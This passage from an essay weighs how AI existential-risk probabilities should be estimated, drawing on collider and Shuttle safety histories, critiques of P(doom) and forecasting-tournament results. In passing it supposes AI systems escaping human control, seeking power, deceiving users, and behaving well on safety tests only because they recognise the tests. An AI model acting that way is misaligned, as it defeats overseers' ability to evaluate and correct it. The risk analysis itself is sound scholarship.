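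The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN also raised the fear that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's 2003 safety report relied on the theory that such black holes would evaporate immediately. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano added two more arguments. If the black holes don't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped the ones that cosmic rays create, and it has survived. If they lose their charge, they should either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

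Ord and colleagues admire this structure because each argument matters only if the previous ones fail. Adding an argument that could fail only for different reasons makes it less likely that they all fail. The claims that followed were less careful. Giddings and Mangano admitted they couldn't guarantee that the Earth would stop such black holes in every scenario, but CERN's new report treated the planet's survival as ruling out danger. CERN told the public that any suggestion of risk was "pure fiction". According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

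No one could justifiably be that sure of the argument. Suppose society will accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument that the LHC is safe has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it might be that low, but nobody had argued that it was.

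Both colliders have since run for years without harm, which was overwhelmingly likely whether the risk was one in a million or one in a trillion. The history partly supports the case against tiny estimates. Experts made mistakes in high-stakes safety arguments and overlooked some for years, but none of these mistakes turned out to have led them to miss a real danger.

### The limit on a low estimate

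Now suppose that a sceptic's argument makes an AI catastrophe a one-in-a-million event, that the sceptic is 99% sure of the argument, and that the risk is 5% if it fails. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05%. The second term contributes 99.8% of it. Improving the argument so that it implied one in a billion would change almost nothing, while becoming 99.9% sure of it would cut the total to about 0.005%.

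The blogger Scott Alexander describes the same mistake in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). In his example, an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of winning, and you know nothing else about the race. That much confidence in the incumbent isn't justified, because political scientists misunderstand their data and programmers write bugs far more often than once in a billion attempts. The model's figure is the confidence inside the argument, while the confidence outside it also allows for the model being wrong.

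A general limit follows without any need to decide which argument is best. Suppose you give weight w to some view, meaning that you think it has probability w of being right, and the risk of catastrophe is e if it is. If the risk is r when the view is wrong, your overall credence has to be

w × e + (1 − w) × r

Your estimate of the overall risk can't consistently be lower than the probability you give to a view multiplied by the risk on that view, because the risk if that view is wrong can't be less than zero. Someone who gives a 10% chance to a view on which the risk is 20% must therefore put the overall risk at 2% or more, even if the danger seems absurd on the views that make up the other 90%.

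| Credence in catastrophe | Most weight it allows on a view with 5% risk | Most weight it allows on a view with 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| One in a million | 0.002% | 0.0002% |

Someone who estimates the risk at 0.1% must therefore be at least 98% sure that any view on which the risk is 5% is mistaken. That is demanding but possible. An estimate of one in a million would require being at least 99.998% sure.

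The column for 50% matters because a researcher's 5% estimate often combines separate probabilities, for example a 10% chance that advanced AI will be very hard to control and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is. A reader who accepts the 50% can keep an estimate of 0.1% only if they think there is at most a 0.2% chance that AI will be very hard to control.

This calculation differs from averaging one's estimate with the experts' estimates, because w is the reader's own judgment of how likely a view is to be right. The limit follows from the ordinary rules of probability, so it also applies to someone who rejects conciliationism.

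Model error limits very high estimates in the same way. If you give weight w to a view on which the risk is e, your probability of catastrophe can't exceed 1 − w × (1 − e). Yampolskiy's 99.99% therefore allows a weight of at most about 1 in 9,500 on a view with 5% risk. LeCun's ceiling of 0.01% allows up to 1 in 500, so by this measure Yampolskiy has to be much surer than LeCun that the typical researcher is wrong. Model error limits an estimate of 80% far less, because that estimate allows a weight of up to 21%.

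### How often people are wrong when they feel certain

The argument so far assumes that people can't easily become 99.998% sure of anything complicated. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested something close to this in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). They asked people questions with two possible answers, such as which of two causes of death was more common, and then asked for the odds that the chosen answer was right. People who gave odds of 1,000 to 1 should have been wrong about once in a thousand answers, but they were wrong more than one time in ten. Even at a million to one, they were wrong about one time in ten or twenty. Most were willing to bet money on their stated odds.

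The participants were laypeople answering quiz questions, some with surprising answers, and few had much practice with odds in the thousands. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* notes that overconfidence varies with the type of question and is relatively high for general knowledge. Weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players, who regularly find out whether they were right, show little or none. The study shows that a feeling of near certainty is poor evidence for odds of a million to one, especially on a question where there has been no feedback, but it doesn't establish that a thoughtful sceptic at 99.9% is wrong one time in ten.

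Professionals' estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk can be compared with a real record. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Yet about 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and Feynman doubted that even 1 in 1,000 was achievable. The managers justified their figure partly by claiming that, because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

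The fleet flew 135 missions in all, according to NASA's *The Space Shuttle*, and two of them, Challenger and Columbia, ended in the loss of the shuttle, a rate of about 1 in 68. Exactly two losses in 135 flights are about 260,000 times more probable if the engineers' figure is right than if the managers' is. The comparison is slightly unfair because Feynman collected the engineers' opinions after Challenger. For the 110 later flights alone, which had one loss, the likelihood ratio is still about 330.

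Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early shuttle flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports a NASA reconstruction that put the risk on the first mission at 1 in 12. The paper estimates that by the time of Challenger, the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) explains that safety hardly improved over the first 25 flights because the main dangers became apparent only after the accidents.

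Nuclear power had a similar history. A careful study in the 1970s predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world has had three in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate, and the first two came within the first 4,000 reactor-years.

These factors of four, five and ten are much smaller than the thousandfold correction in Ord's example, which gives sceptics a reasonable reply. Detailed assessments by people who studied the actual machine were too low, but not wildly. If an equally careful assessment of AI gave 0.01%, a correction of similar size would raise it to perhaps 0.1%. The managers' figure, which didn't come from a detailed assessment, was off by a factor of more than a thousand. A sceptic would have to say whether a 0.01% estimate for AI is more like the detailed assessments or the managers' figure, and no one has been able to analyse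 AI component by component, as engineers did for reactors.

### Why lottery players don't need a correction

One objection is that people use tiny probabilities all the time. Ord and colleagues repeat Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't assign probabilities below one in a million. Suppose you hold one of ten million tickets and there is a 1% chance that you have misunderstood how the draw works, perhaps because the organisers cheat or the machine favours some numbers. You still have no reason to expect the mistake to favour your ticket, so your chance of winning if you have misunderstood the draw, P(X|not A), is also about one in ten million, and so is your overall chance.

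The result therefore depends on the size of P(X|not A), which is the part people dispute most for AI. A sceptic can say that finding a flaw in one argument for safety wouldn't make 5% the right figure. People write bad proofs of true theorems, and the collider physicists were apparently right that RHIC was safe despite their mistakes. If one reason for thinking AI safe failed, the sceptic would rely on the others and on whatever starting probability seemed sensible for an unprecedented disaster.

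A historical case supports this reply. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said years later that calculations had put the chance at slightly less than three in a million. Kent could find no calculation that would produce this figure. When he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up and that it was "far, far too large". If a small allowance for possible mistakes is itself invented, adding it can make an estimate worse.

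The 5% figure for AI is the median answer of over a thousand researchers, so it isn't invented in quite this way. It may even be too low for this purpose, because a researcher who says 5% has presumably already allowed for the possibility that the sceptic is right. If that researcher gives the sceptic's argument a 50% chance of being sound, they must think the risk is about 10% if it isn't. The sceptic needn't accept the researcher's estimate of that risk, but still has to make one, and a very low estimate needs its own justification.

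Contrary to another objection, allowing for error doesn't set a minimum probability for every imaginable disaster. Such a minimum would be impossible, because only one disaster can be the one that finishes humanity off. If the minimum were 0.1%, the probabilities of 2,000 different candidates would add up to at least 200%. With w × e, someone who thinks a prophecy has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right can keep their credence at about that level. Ord and colleagues make a related point about dropping a pencil. They can't completely rule out that this would destroy the world, but they have no more reason to fear dropping it than holding on to it.

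Yet people rarely know how much weight a strange idea deserves, and in practice the method can favor claims that nobody can test. The blogger titotal (2024), in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, imagines a journalist asking a cosmologist how likely it is that we live in a simulation that its makers will shut down. The cosmologist has no idea, but when pressed to express his uncertainty in numbers, he gives a 1% chance that the probability lies between 10% and 100%, a 1% chance that it lies between 1% and 10%, and so on down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. His median is about 10⁻⁵⁰, but the newspaper takes the mean and reports that he puts the risk at 1 in 230.

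The arithmetic is right, but about nine tenths of the result comes from the top band, which the cosmologist gave 1% only because he treated every band alike. If he had considered the top two bands and assigned one in a billion to each, the result would have been about a hundred times smaller. The mistake is to treat an even spread across the bands as if it represented ignorance. Still, titotal is right that asteroid risk ranks lower in such comparisons for a bad reason. Astronomers have gathered evidence that lets them rule out high risks from asteroids, whereas nobody can gather evidence about the simulation.

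The same warning applies to anyone who puts the risk from AI at a few per cent merely because they can't rule it out. It applies less to someone who gives weight to a particular account of how AI systems could escape human control, because people can test parts of that account on real systems.

### When a very small number is earned

Lotteries, colliders and asteroids suggest what it takes to justify a very small probability. A claim that a particular lottery ticket will win is highly specific, one of ten million equally likely possibilities, and an error in our understanding wouldn't favor that ticket over the others. For colliders, physicists had well-tested theories and a natural experiment that had run for billions of years. Experts put the yearly chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion because astronomers can track the objects and compute their orbits. *Some thoughts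 on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that even for asteroids, the evidence and models remain substantially imperfect.

A track record can also justify a small estimate, but only if it is very long. It takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that something fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. Benjamin and colleagues suggest dropping the allowance for unknown dangers only after at least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and only if its risk has visibly levelled off. For new technology that people develop under significant time pressure, with cost or schedule mattering as much as safety, they add an allowance of about four times the known risk, and up to nine times in extreme cases.

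AI has no such record. People have used existing models billions of times without causing an existential catastrophe, but those models differ from the systems that worry researchers. Feynman criticised NASA for similar reasoning about the shuttle's rubber seals. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights without destroying the vehicle, and officials treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. He compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. He also pointed out that when a risk isn't tiny, near failures usually come before a disaster. A low estimate of AI risk would be easier to defend if near failures remained rare as systems became more capable.

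There is also no well-tested theory of what goals advanced AI systems will have. Engineers who disagree about a bridge mostly disagree about loads and materials and share an understanding of how bridges collapse, whereas AI sceptics and safety researchers dispute the mechanism itself, including whether trained systems would seek power at all. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that a probability for a bridge collapse differs in structure from a personal P(doom). AI also has no counterpart to cosmic rays. The nearest natural experiment is the arrival of human intelligence among other animals, which happened once and was bad for many of them.

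A tiny probability is easier to justify for a specific claim than for a broad one. "AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100" is broad, because it covers many routes to catastrophe and most of a century. Even someone who is very worried about AI could reasonably give a tiny probability to the claim that one particular company's system will kill everyone next March. A short deadline also narrows a claim, but this lowers the probability less than one might think. The expert panel's median for a global catastrophe by 2030 was 1% if AI progress is rapid. Someone who accepts that figure and gives rapid progress a 20% chance must put the overall probability at 0.2% or higher.

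A sceptic can still try to make up for the missing record and theory with several separate arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did. For example, the sceptic might argue that AI won't rapidly improve itself, that developers can shape its values, and that people will respond in time to any trouble. If each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, all three fail only once in a thousand cases. If catastrophe then has a 5% chance, the total risk is 0.005%. But all three could fail together if AI became much more capable much sooner than the sceptic expected, because it might then improve itself faster, be harder to shape and leave people less time to respond. A 2% chance of such a surprise, with the same 5% risk of catastrophe, raises the total to about 0.1%.

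## The case for giving no number

Adjusting a low estimate to account for model error requires knowing both the chance that the argument behind it fails and the risk if it does. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no model can supply these numbers, because a model can't estimate the probability that it is wrong. Anyone who allows for error therefore has to guess. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind academics or companies making such guesses, but they think governments shouldn't base policy on them.

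Narayanan and Kapoor ask what evidence supports estimates of extinction risk from AI, and look for it in past cases, in models and in forecasters' judgement. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would likewise ask for their evidence before taking the figure seriously.

### Past cases, models and judgement

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some intuition, but this matters little for car accidents, where different datasets might change the estimate by 20%. Philip Tetlock, known for his research on superforecasters, argues that even a Greek exit from the euro had useful comparisons, such as other failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and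 accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Scott Alexander, who does give a number, shows how much the choice of reference class can matter. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture began, none of which killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0%. But he also counts about a dozen times when an ancestor of ours gave rise to a more intelligent species that wiped it out, which makes the base rate about 100%. The second count is questionable, since a species can also disappear by evolving into its successor. Still, a sceptic who relies on the count of inventions has to explain why AI should be classed with inventions like the printing press, and the low estimate will rest mostly on that explanation.

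Even a large dataset may not make an estimate of extinction risk reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal uses a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which deadlier attacks become rarer in a regular way. Extending the trend to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the trend holds as death tolls rise about a thousandfold, but would have to continue for another factor of ten million to reach extinction. A very slight downward curve over that range could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

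A good model can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to destroy agriculture. The nearest equivalents for AI estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these models far shakier, and the models don't address whether people would lose control of the system. Carlsmith's six steps don't make up for the missing cases either, because each probability is a judgement.

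The only remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a high estimate from an AI expert and a low one from a superforecaster could differ by a factor of a hundred or more, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation, such as that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. They conclude that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches more credible than anyone else's. They also doubt that a good record of forecasting elections or wars would carry over to such a different question.

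The forecasters' reasons probably can't justify choosing 3% over 1%, but some hunches can still be better than others. A researcher who tests every day whether models deceive their users knows something relevant that most people don't, even if no formula turns that knowledge into a percentage.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see no reason why pooling forecasts should help if most forecasters share the same biases. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that averaging baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. But averaging does cancel some errors if they point in different directions. Her objection depends on the estimates containing no information at all, which is harder to show than that they contain little.

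### Reasons that citizens can examine

Someone who publishes odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore them. A government does have to explain a probability it uses to restrict what people do. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, it would have to justify the loss to people who wanted to use them. An expert estimate of a 5% existential risk wouldn't be enough, because the experts can't explain why it is 5%.

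For the same reason, they discuss only why estimates may be too high. They think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI, because those people rely on high estimates. They would examine why estimates may be too low if someone argued for restrictions from a low estimate.

This argument is persuasive if allowing AI development is the neutral choice. But companies that build superintelligence expose everyone, including people who never agreed to it, to whatever risk it carries. A citizen who thinks the risk is 10% could say that the government is letting companies endanger them because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Which side owes the justification is a political question that the unreliability of the estimates doesn't settle.

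Numbers can also mislead the officials who receive them. Experts were bewildered when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer to skip the numbers, because they think experts are turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers that policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) makes a similar complaint about how the public interprets these numbers. Gold, a software engineer, accepts that private probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but argues that when Anthropic's head of alignment science says "10%", most people assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. Gold thinks researchers should explain in public how things could go wrong, without attaching a probability.

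Even Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate of 10–20% is among the most quoted, said in a recent BBC interview that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", though he called 10% "not unreasonable" (quoted in Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

Harford also questions whether an accurate estimate would be very useful. Strategic planners at a maker of mainframe computers once forecast world demand for computing power, measured in instructions per second. Their total might have been exactly right, but the company needed to know whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and games consoles, and the planners hadn't seriously considered that. An accurate P(doom) would leave out whether the danger came from a system that escaped control or from people who used one as a weapon, and the two call for different precautions.

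### A range instead of a number

An imprecise credence formally represents one person's belief as a range or set of probabilities, which lets that person decline to give a single number without giving up on probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, explains the appeal of this approach before arguing against it. In Elga's example, a stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nobody could say with confidence whether the chance that the next object is toothpaste is 18%, 54% or 91%, and thinking faster wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't favour any of these figures.

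The philosopher Isaac Levi thought giving a precise probability in some such cases would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Another philosopher, James Joyce, calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set of probabilities that represents a person's beliefs to a committee in their head. Each member has a precise credence, and the person definitely believes only what all the members agree on. Suppose the members' credences that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century range from 0.01% to 10%. The person then thinks the catastrophe is less likely than rolling a six with a die (about 17%) and more likely than a one-in-a-million accident. They have no view on whether it is more or less likely than drawing the ace of spades from a pack (about 2%).

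An imprecise credence differs from a best guess with a margin of error. A person who thought every figure in the range equally likely to be right would have an overall credence of about 5%, and could act on it. Someone with an imprecise credence declines to weight the figures at all, because the evidence doesn't show how to weight them.

A range can also distinguish a known chance from an unknown one. Suppose many tests show that one coin lands heads half the time, while another coin's bias is unknown. Someone with precise credences would usually give heads 50% for both coins, but someone with imprecise credences could give 50% for the first and a range of 0% to 100% for the second.

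A range still needs a number at each end. Someone who can't justify 0.1% may find it just as hard to justify starting the range at 0.01% instead of 0.001%. Some philosophers reply that the boundaries should be vague too. That probably matches how people think, but it makes the range harder to use.

### Ranges that never narrow

When new evidence arrives, each member of the committee updates by Bayes' rule. The table shows what happens to the range from 0.01% to 10%.

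| Evidence | Lowest credence | Highest credence |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.01% | 10% |
| Ten times more probable if catastrophe is coming | 0.1% | 53% |
| Ten times less probable if catastrophe is coming | 0.001% | 1.1% |
| Members disagree: the lowest halves its odds, the highest doubles them | 0.005% | 18% |

In the second and third rows, all the members agree about what the evidence means, so the whole range moves but the highest odds remain 1,111 times the lowest. In the last row, the members interpret the evidence differently, and the range widens. For example, an AI system that passes every safety test might reassure one member, while another suspects that it behaved well because it recognised the tests.

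Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* shows how serious this problem can become. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias, so your credence in heads covers everything between 0% and 100%. If you flip it a thousand times and get 500 heads, the coin must be very close to fair, yet your range stays exactly as wide as before.

The reason is that, however many times you flip the coin, some members of the committee are stubborn enough to have hardly moved. One member might start at 10% as if they had already seen ten flips with one head. After 1,000 real flips with 500 heads, their total is 501 heads in 1,010, and they move to 49.6%. Another might start at 10% as if they had seen a million flips with 100,000 heads, and the same real flips move them only to 10.04%.

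Joyce accepts this result for the coin. He says that someone who knows nothing about its bias also knows nothing about how the flips should change their mind. Vallinder replies that the problem extends beyond odd coins. If the committee must include every credence that the evidence allows, then before any evidence arrives it will cover nearly the whole scale on almost every question, and much of what we seem to learn from experience becomes impossible to learn.

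The obvious solution is to leave the most stubborn members off the committee. The evidence doesn't exclude them, so Vallinder thinks this works only if people may choose their starting range partly by personal judgement. But imprecise credences were attractive because they avoided going beyond the evidence. Someone who picks a range of 0.01% to 10% by judgement goes beyond it much as someone who picks 0.1% does, although the range commits them to less.

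### Elga's bets

Elga objects that a range permits foolish choices. His example uses a range from 10% to 80%, but it also works with 0.01% to 10%. Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, so suppose a person has this range for a disaster that people would survive, such as an AI system causing a thousand deaths next year. A bookmaker announces two bets, then offers them one right after the other.

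| | If the disaster happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $98 | Win $2 |
| Bet B | Win $99 | Lose $1 |
| Both bets | Win $1 | Win $1 |

For a credence of p, the expected value of bet A is 2 − 100p dollars and that of bet B is 100p − 1 dollars, so A is worth taking below 2% and B above 1%. Anyone with a precise credence will therefore want at least one of them. But a committee whose members' credences range from 0.01% to 10% will disagree about each bet, so it seems reasonable to turn down A and then B. A person who does this ends up with nothing, when taking both bets would have guaranteed a dollar.

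One could tell this person to bet according to the middle of the range, about 5%. Elga replies that evidence too vague to justify believing exactly 5% is also too vague to justify betting as if one did. Another proposal is that refusing bet A should make the person more confident that the disaster will happen, so that they then accept bet B, but turning down a bet isn't evidence about AI. A third is to let the person refuse either bet but not both. Elga objects that for someone who cares only about money, bet B offers the same possible gains and losses whether or not they have already refused bet A, so the earlier refusal shouldn't matter.

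In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that he had wrongly dismissed the rule of choosing the option whose worst expected value across the committee is highest. A person who follows this rule can foresee that they would take B after taking A, guaranteeing a gain of one dollar, and that they would refuse B after refusing A. They therefore take both. However, the rule sometimes requires paying to avoid relevant information.

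Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga asked for too much, because a decision rule can be reasonable even if it permits someone to refuse both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a range of probabilities could accurately describe what a person believes even if it caused trouble with decisions. People also have trouble choosing consistently between goods they can't compare, but few would conclude from this that all goods must be comparable.

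Defenders of using a range of probabilities seem to have shown that someone can hold one without being foolish. They haven't agreed on how that person should act, which matters more for decisions about AI than when only a dollar is at stake.

### What numbers are for

Alexander defends putting probabilities on unique events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). People are very unlikely to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Andromeda would require overturning physics as we know it. A percentage shows such differences, which words like "very unlikely" hide. He denies that a precise figure claims more knowledge than the speaker has. A fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction both have a 50% chance of heads, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows about them.

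Alexander may be right about what a probability means even if Gold is right about how the public interprets it. But Gold's remedy would lose information, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both say "AI poses serious risks."

Alexander responds to the complaint that people use P(doom) instead of arguing. He says that quoting the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% is like saying that climatologists believe in global warming. A listener learns that somebody knowledgeable has found the arguments convincing, and can then read them. The comparison makes P(doom) seem better supported than it is, because climatologists have tested models and a broad consensus.

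Alexander's weakest claim is that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Ignorance doesn't justify that figure, because the probability depends on how the possibilities are divided. Vallinder describes an urn of marbles whose colours are completely unknown. If the possibilities are "black" and "not black", the chance of black is 50%, but if they are the eleven basic colours of English, it is one in eleven. Similarly, "AI kills everyone", "AI leaves things much as they are" and "AI makes everyone rich" can't each have a 50% chance. Alexander himself makes nearly the same point against people who list a hundred possible futures and give extinction 1%. He also agrees that nobody is totally ignorant here, since we know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that AI is more dangerous than a simple invention such as a new nutcracker.

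Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept Alexander's defence of probabilities for unique events. They say they object only to basing policy on these particular estimates of existential risk from AI, given how little supports them.

Numbers also let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Suppose someone puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million. They also think there is a 1% chance that hackers will use AI to shut down the US power grid for a day, and say that this would raise their estimate to 0.1%. Their current estimate should then be at least 1% of 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the number they gave. If they had only called the risk "negligible", they might never have noticed the inconsistency.

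Narayanan and Kapoor don't entirely avoid numbers either. They say Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%.

In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say that it is low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", which is itself a forecast about existential risk. Englander agreed that governments should look for policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, but asked why those policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high.

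A reader who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently cite Narayanan and Kapoor to dismiss Hubinger's 10%. Their argument counts just as much against 0.1%, which is not based on any better reference class or model.

### Whether no number means zero

One danger of giving no number is that people will hear "nobody knows" as "don't worry". Another commenter on the essay, who puts the risk at perhaps 1 in 10,000, thought the essay encouraged this. Suppose we received reliable but vague news that aliens would reach the Earth in twenty years. We would have no past cases and very little theory to go on, but hardly anyone would take that as a reason to relax.

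Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of possible risks and are helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible". But someone who was certain that the risk was zero could support every policy that passes this test. A costly measure whose only benefit was to prevent extinction would fail it, however high the risk is. For such measures, the test has the same effect as an estimate of zero.

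Giving no number differs from giving a probability of zero because it leaves room for new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a person at exactly 0% can never change their mind, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond faster to evidence, and accept that forecasts of AI risk could in theory become reliable. They don't say how strong the evidence would have to be to justify restrictions, and it is hard to see how anyone could decide that without some idea of how probable the danger had become.

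A range leaves a similar choice open. Suppose a safety measure would remove the risk completely and is worth its cost if the risk is above 1%. An official whose committee members give estimates from 0.01% to 10% could choose the option with the better worst case and adopt the measure, as someone who put the risk at 10% would. If the official instead refused to act until every member agreed, the member at 0.01% would block the measure, and the official would have made the same decision as someone who put the risk at 0.01%, despite giving no number.

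## Whether forecasting records show whom to trust

Goldman thought an expert's past record may be a novice's best guide to whom to trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that a good record of forecasting elections or wars would carry over to forecasting human extinction. The largest attempt to find out whether it does is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology.

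Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The organisers gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Because forecasts for dates as late as 2100 could not be checked soon enough to pay participants for accuracy, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. This method rewards participants for correctly predicting what the others will forecast.

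Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
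| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Some participants stressed that killing everyone would be hard because millions of people live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to reach. Others argued that an AI might need to succeed only once.

If the reader's 0.1% refers to extinction by 2100, it is about a quarter of the superforecasters' median and a thirtieth of the experts'. If it refers to extinction by 2030, it is five times the experts' 2022 median and a thousand times the superforecasters'.

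### Why months of discussion changed so little

The organisers expected the two groups to converge. But Avital Morris, reflecting on the tournament with the institute, reports that the groups disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that had divided people most, such as extinction from AI by 2100. If a superforecaster at 0.38% and an expert at 3% had treated each other as peers and averaged their log odds, both would have finished at about 1.1%.

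Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other participants would be about the long run. This explanation may well be right, but superforecasters who gave very low figures for 2100 would not soon be proved wrong either.

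There are also more mundane explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, several participants blamed the format, in which they exchanged written notes with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the question. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

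About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This is the selection problem that Sempere described, and it makes the experts' 3% estimate weaker evidence of what people who understand AI generally think.

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, appear to support the low estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, so the reader's 0.1% would be ordinary among the best scorers. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small group who have often discussed forecasts with one another. And if most participants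 shared a mistaken view, reciprocal scoring would give the highest scores to the people who best predicted it.

### The questions that have resolved

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

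| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

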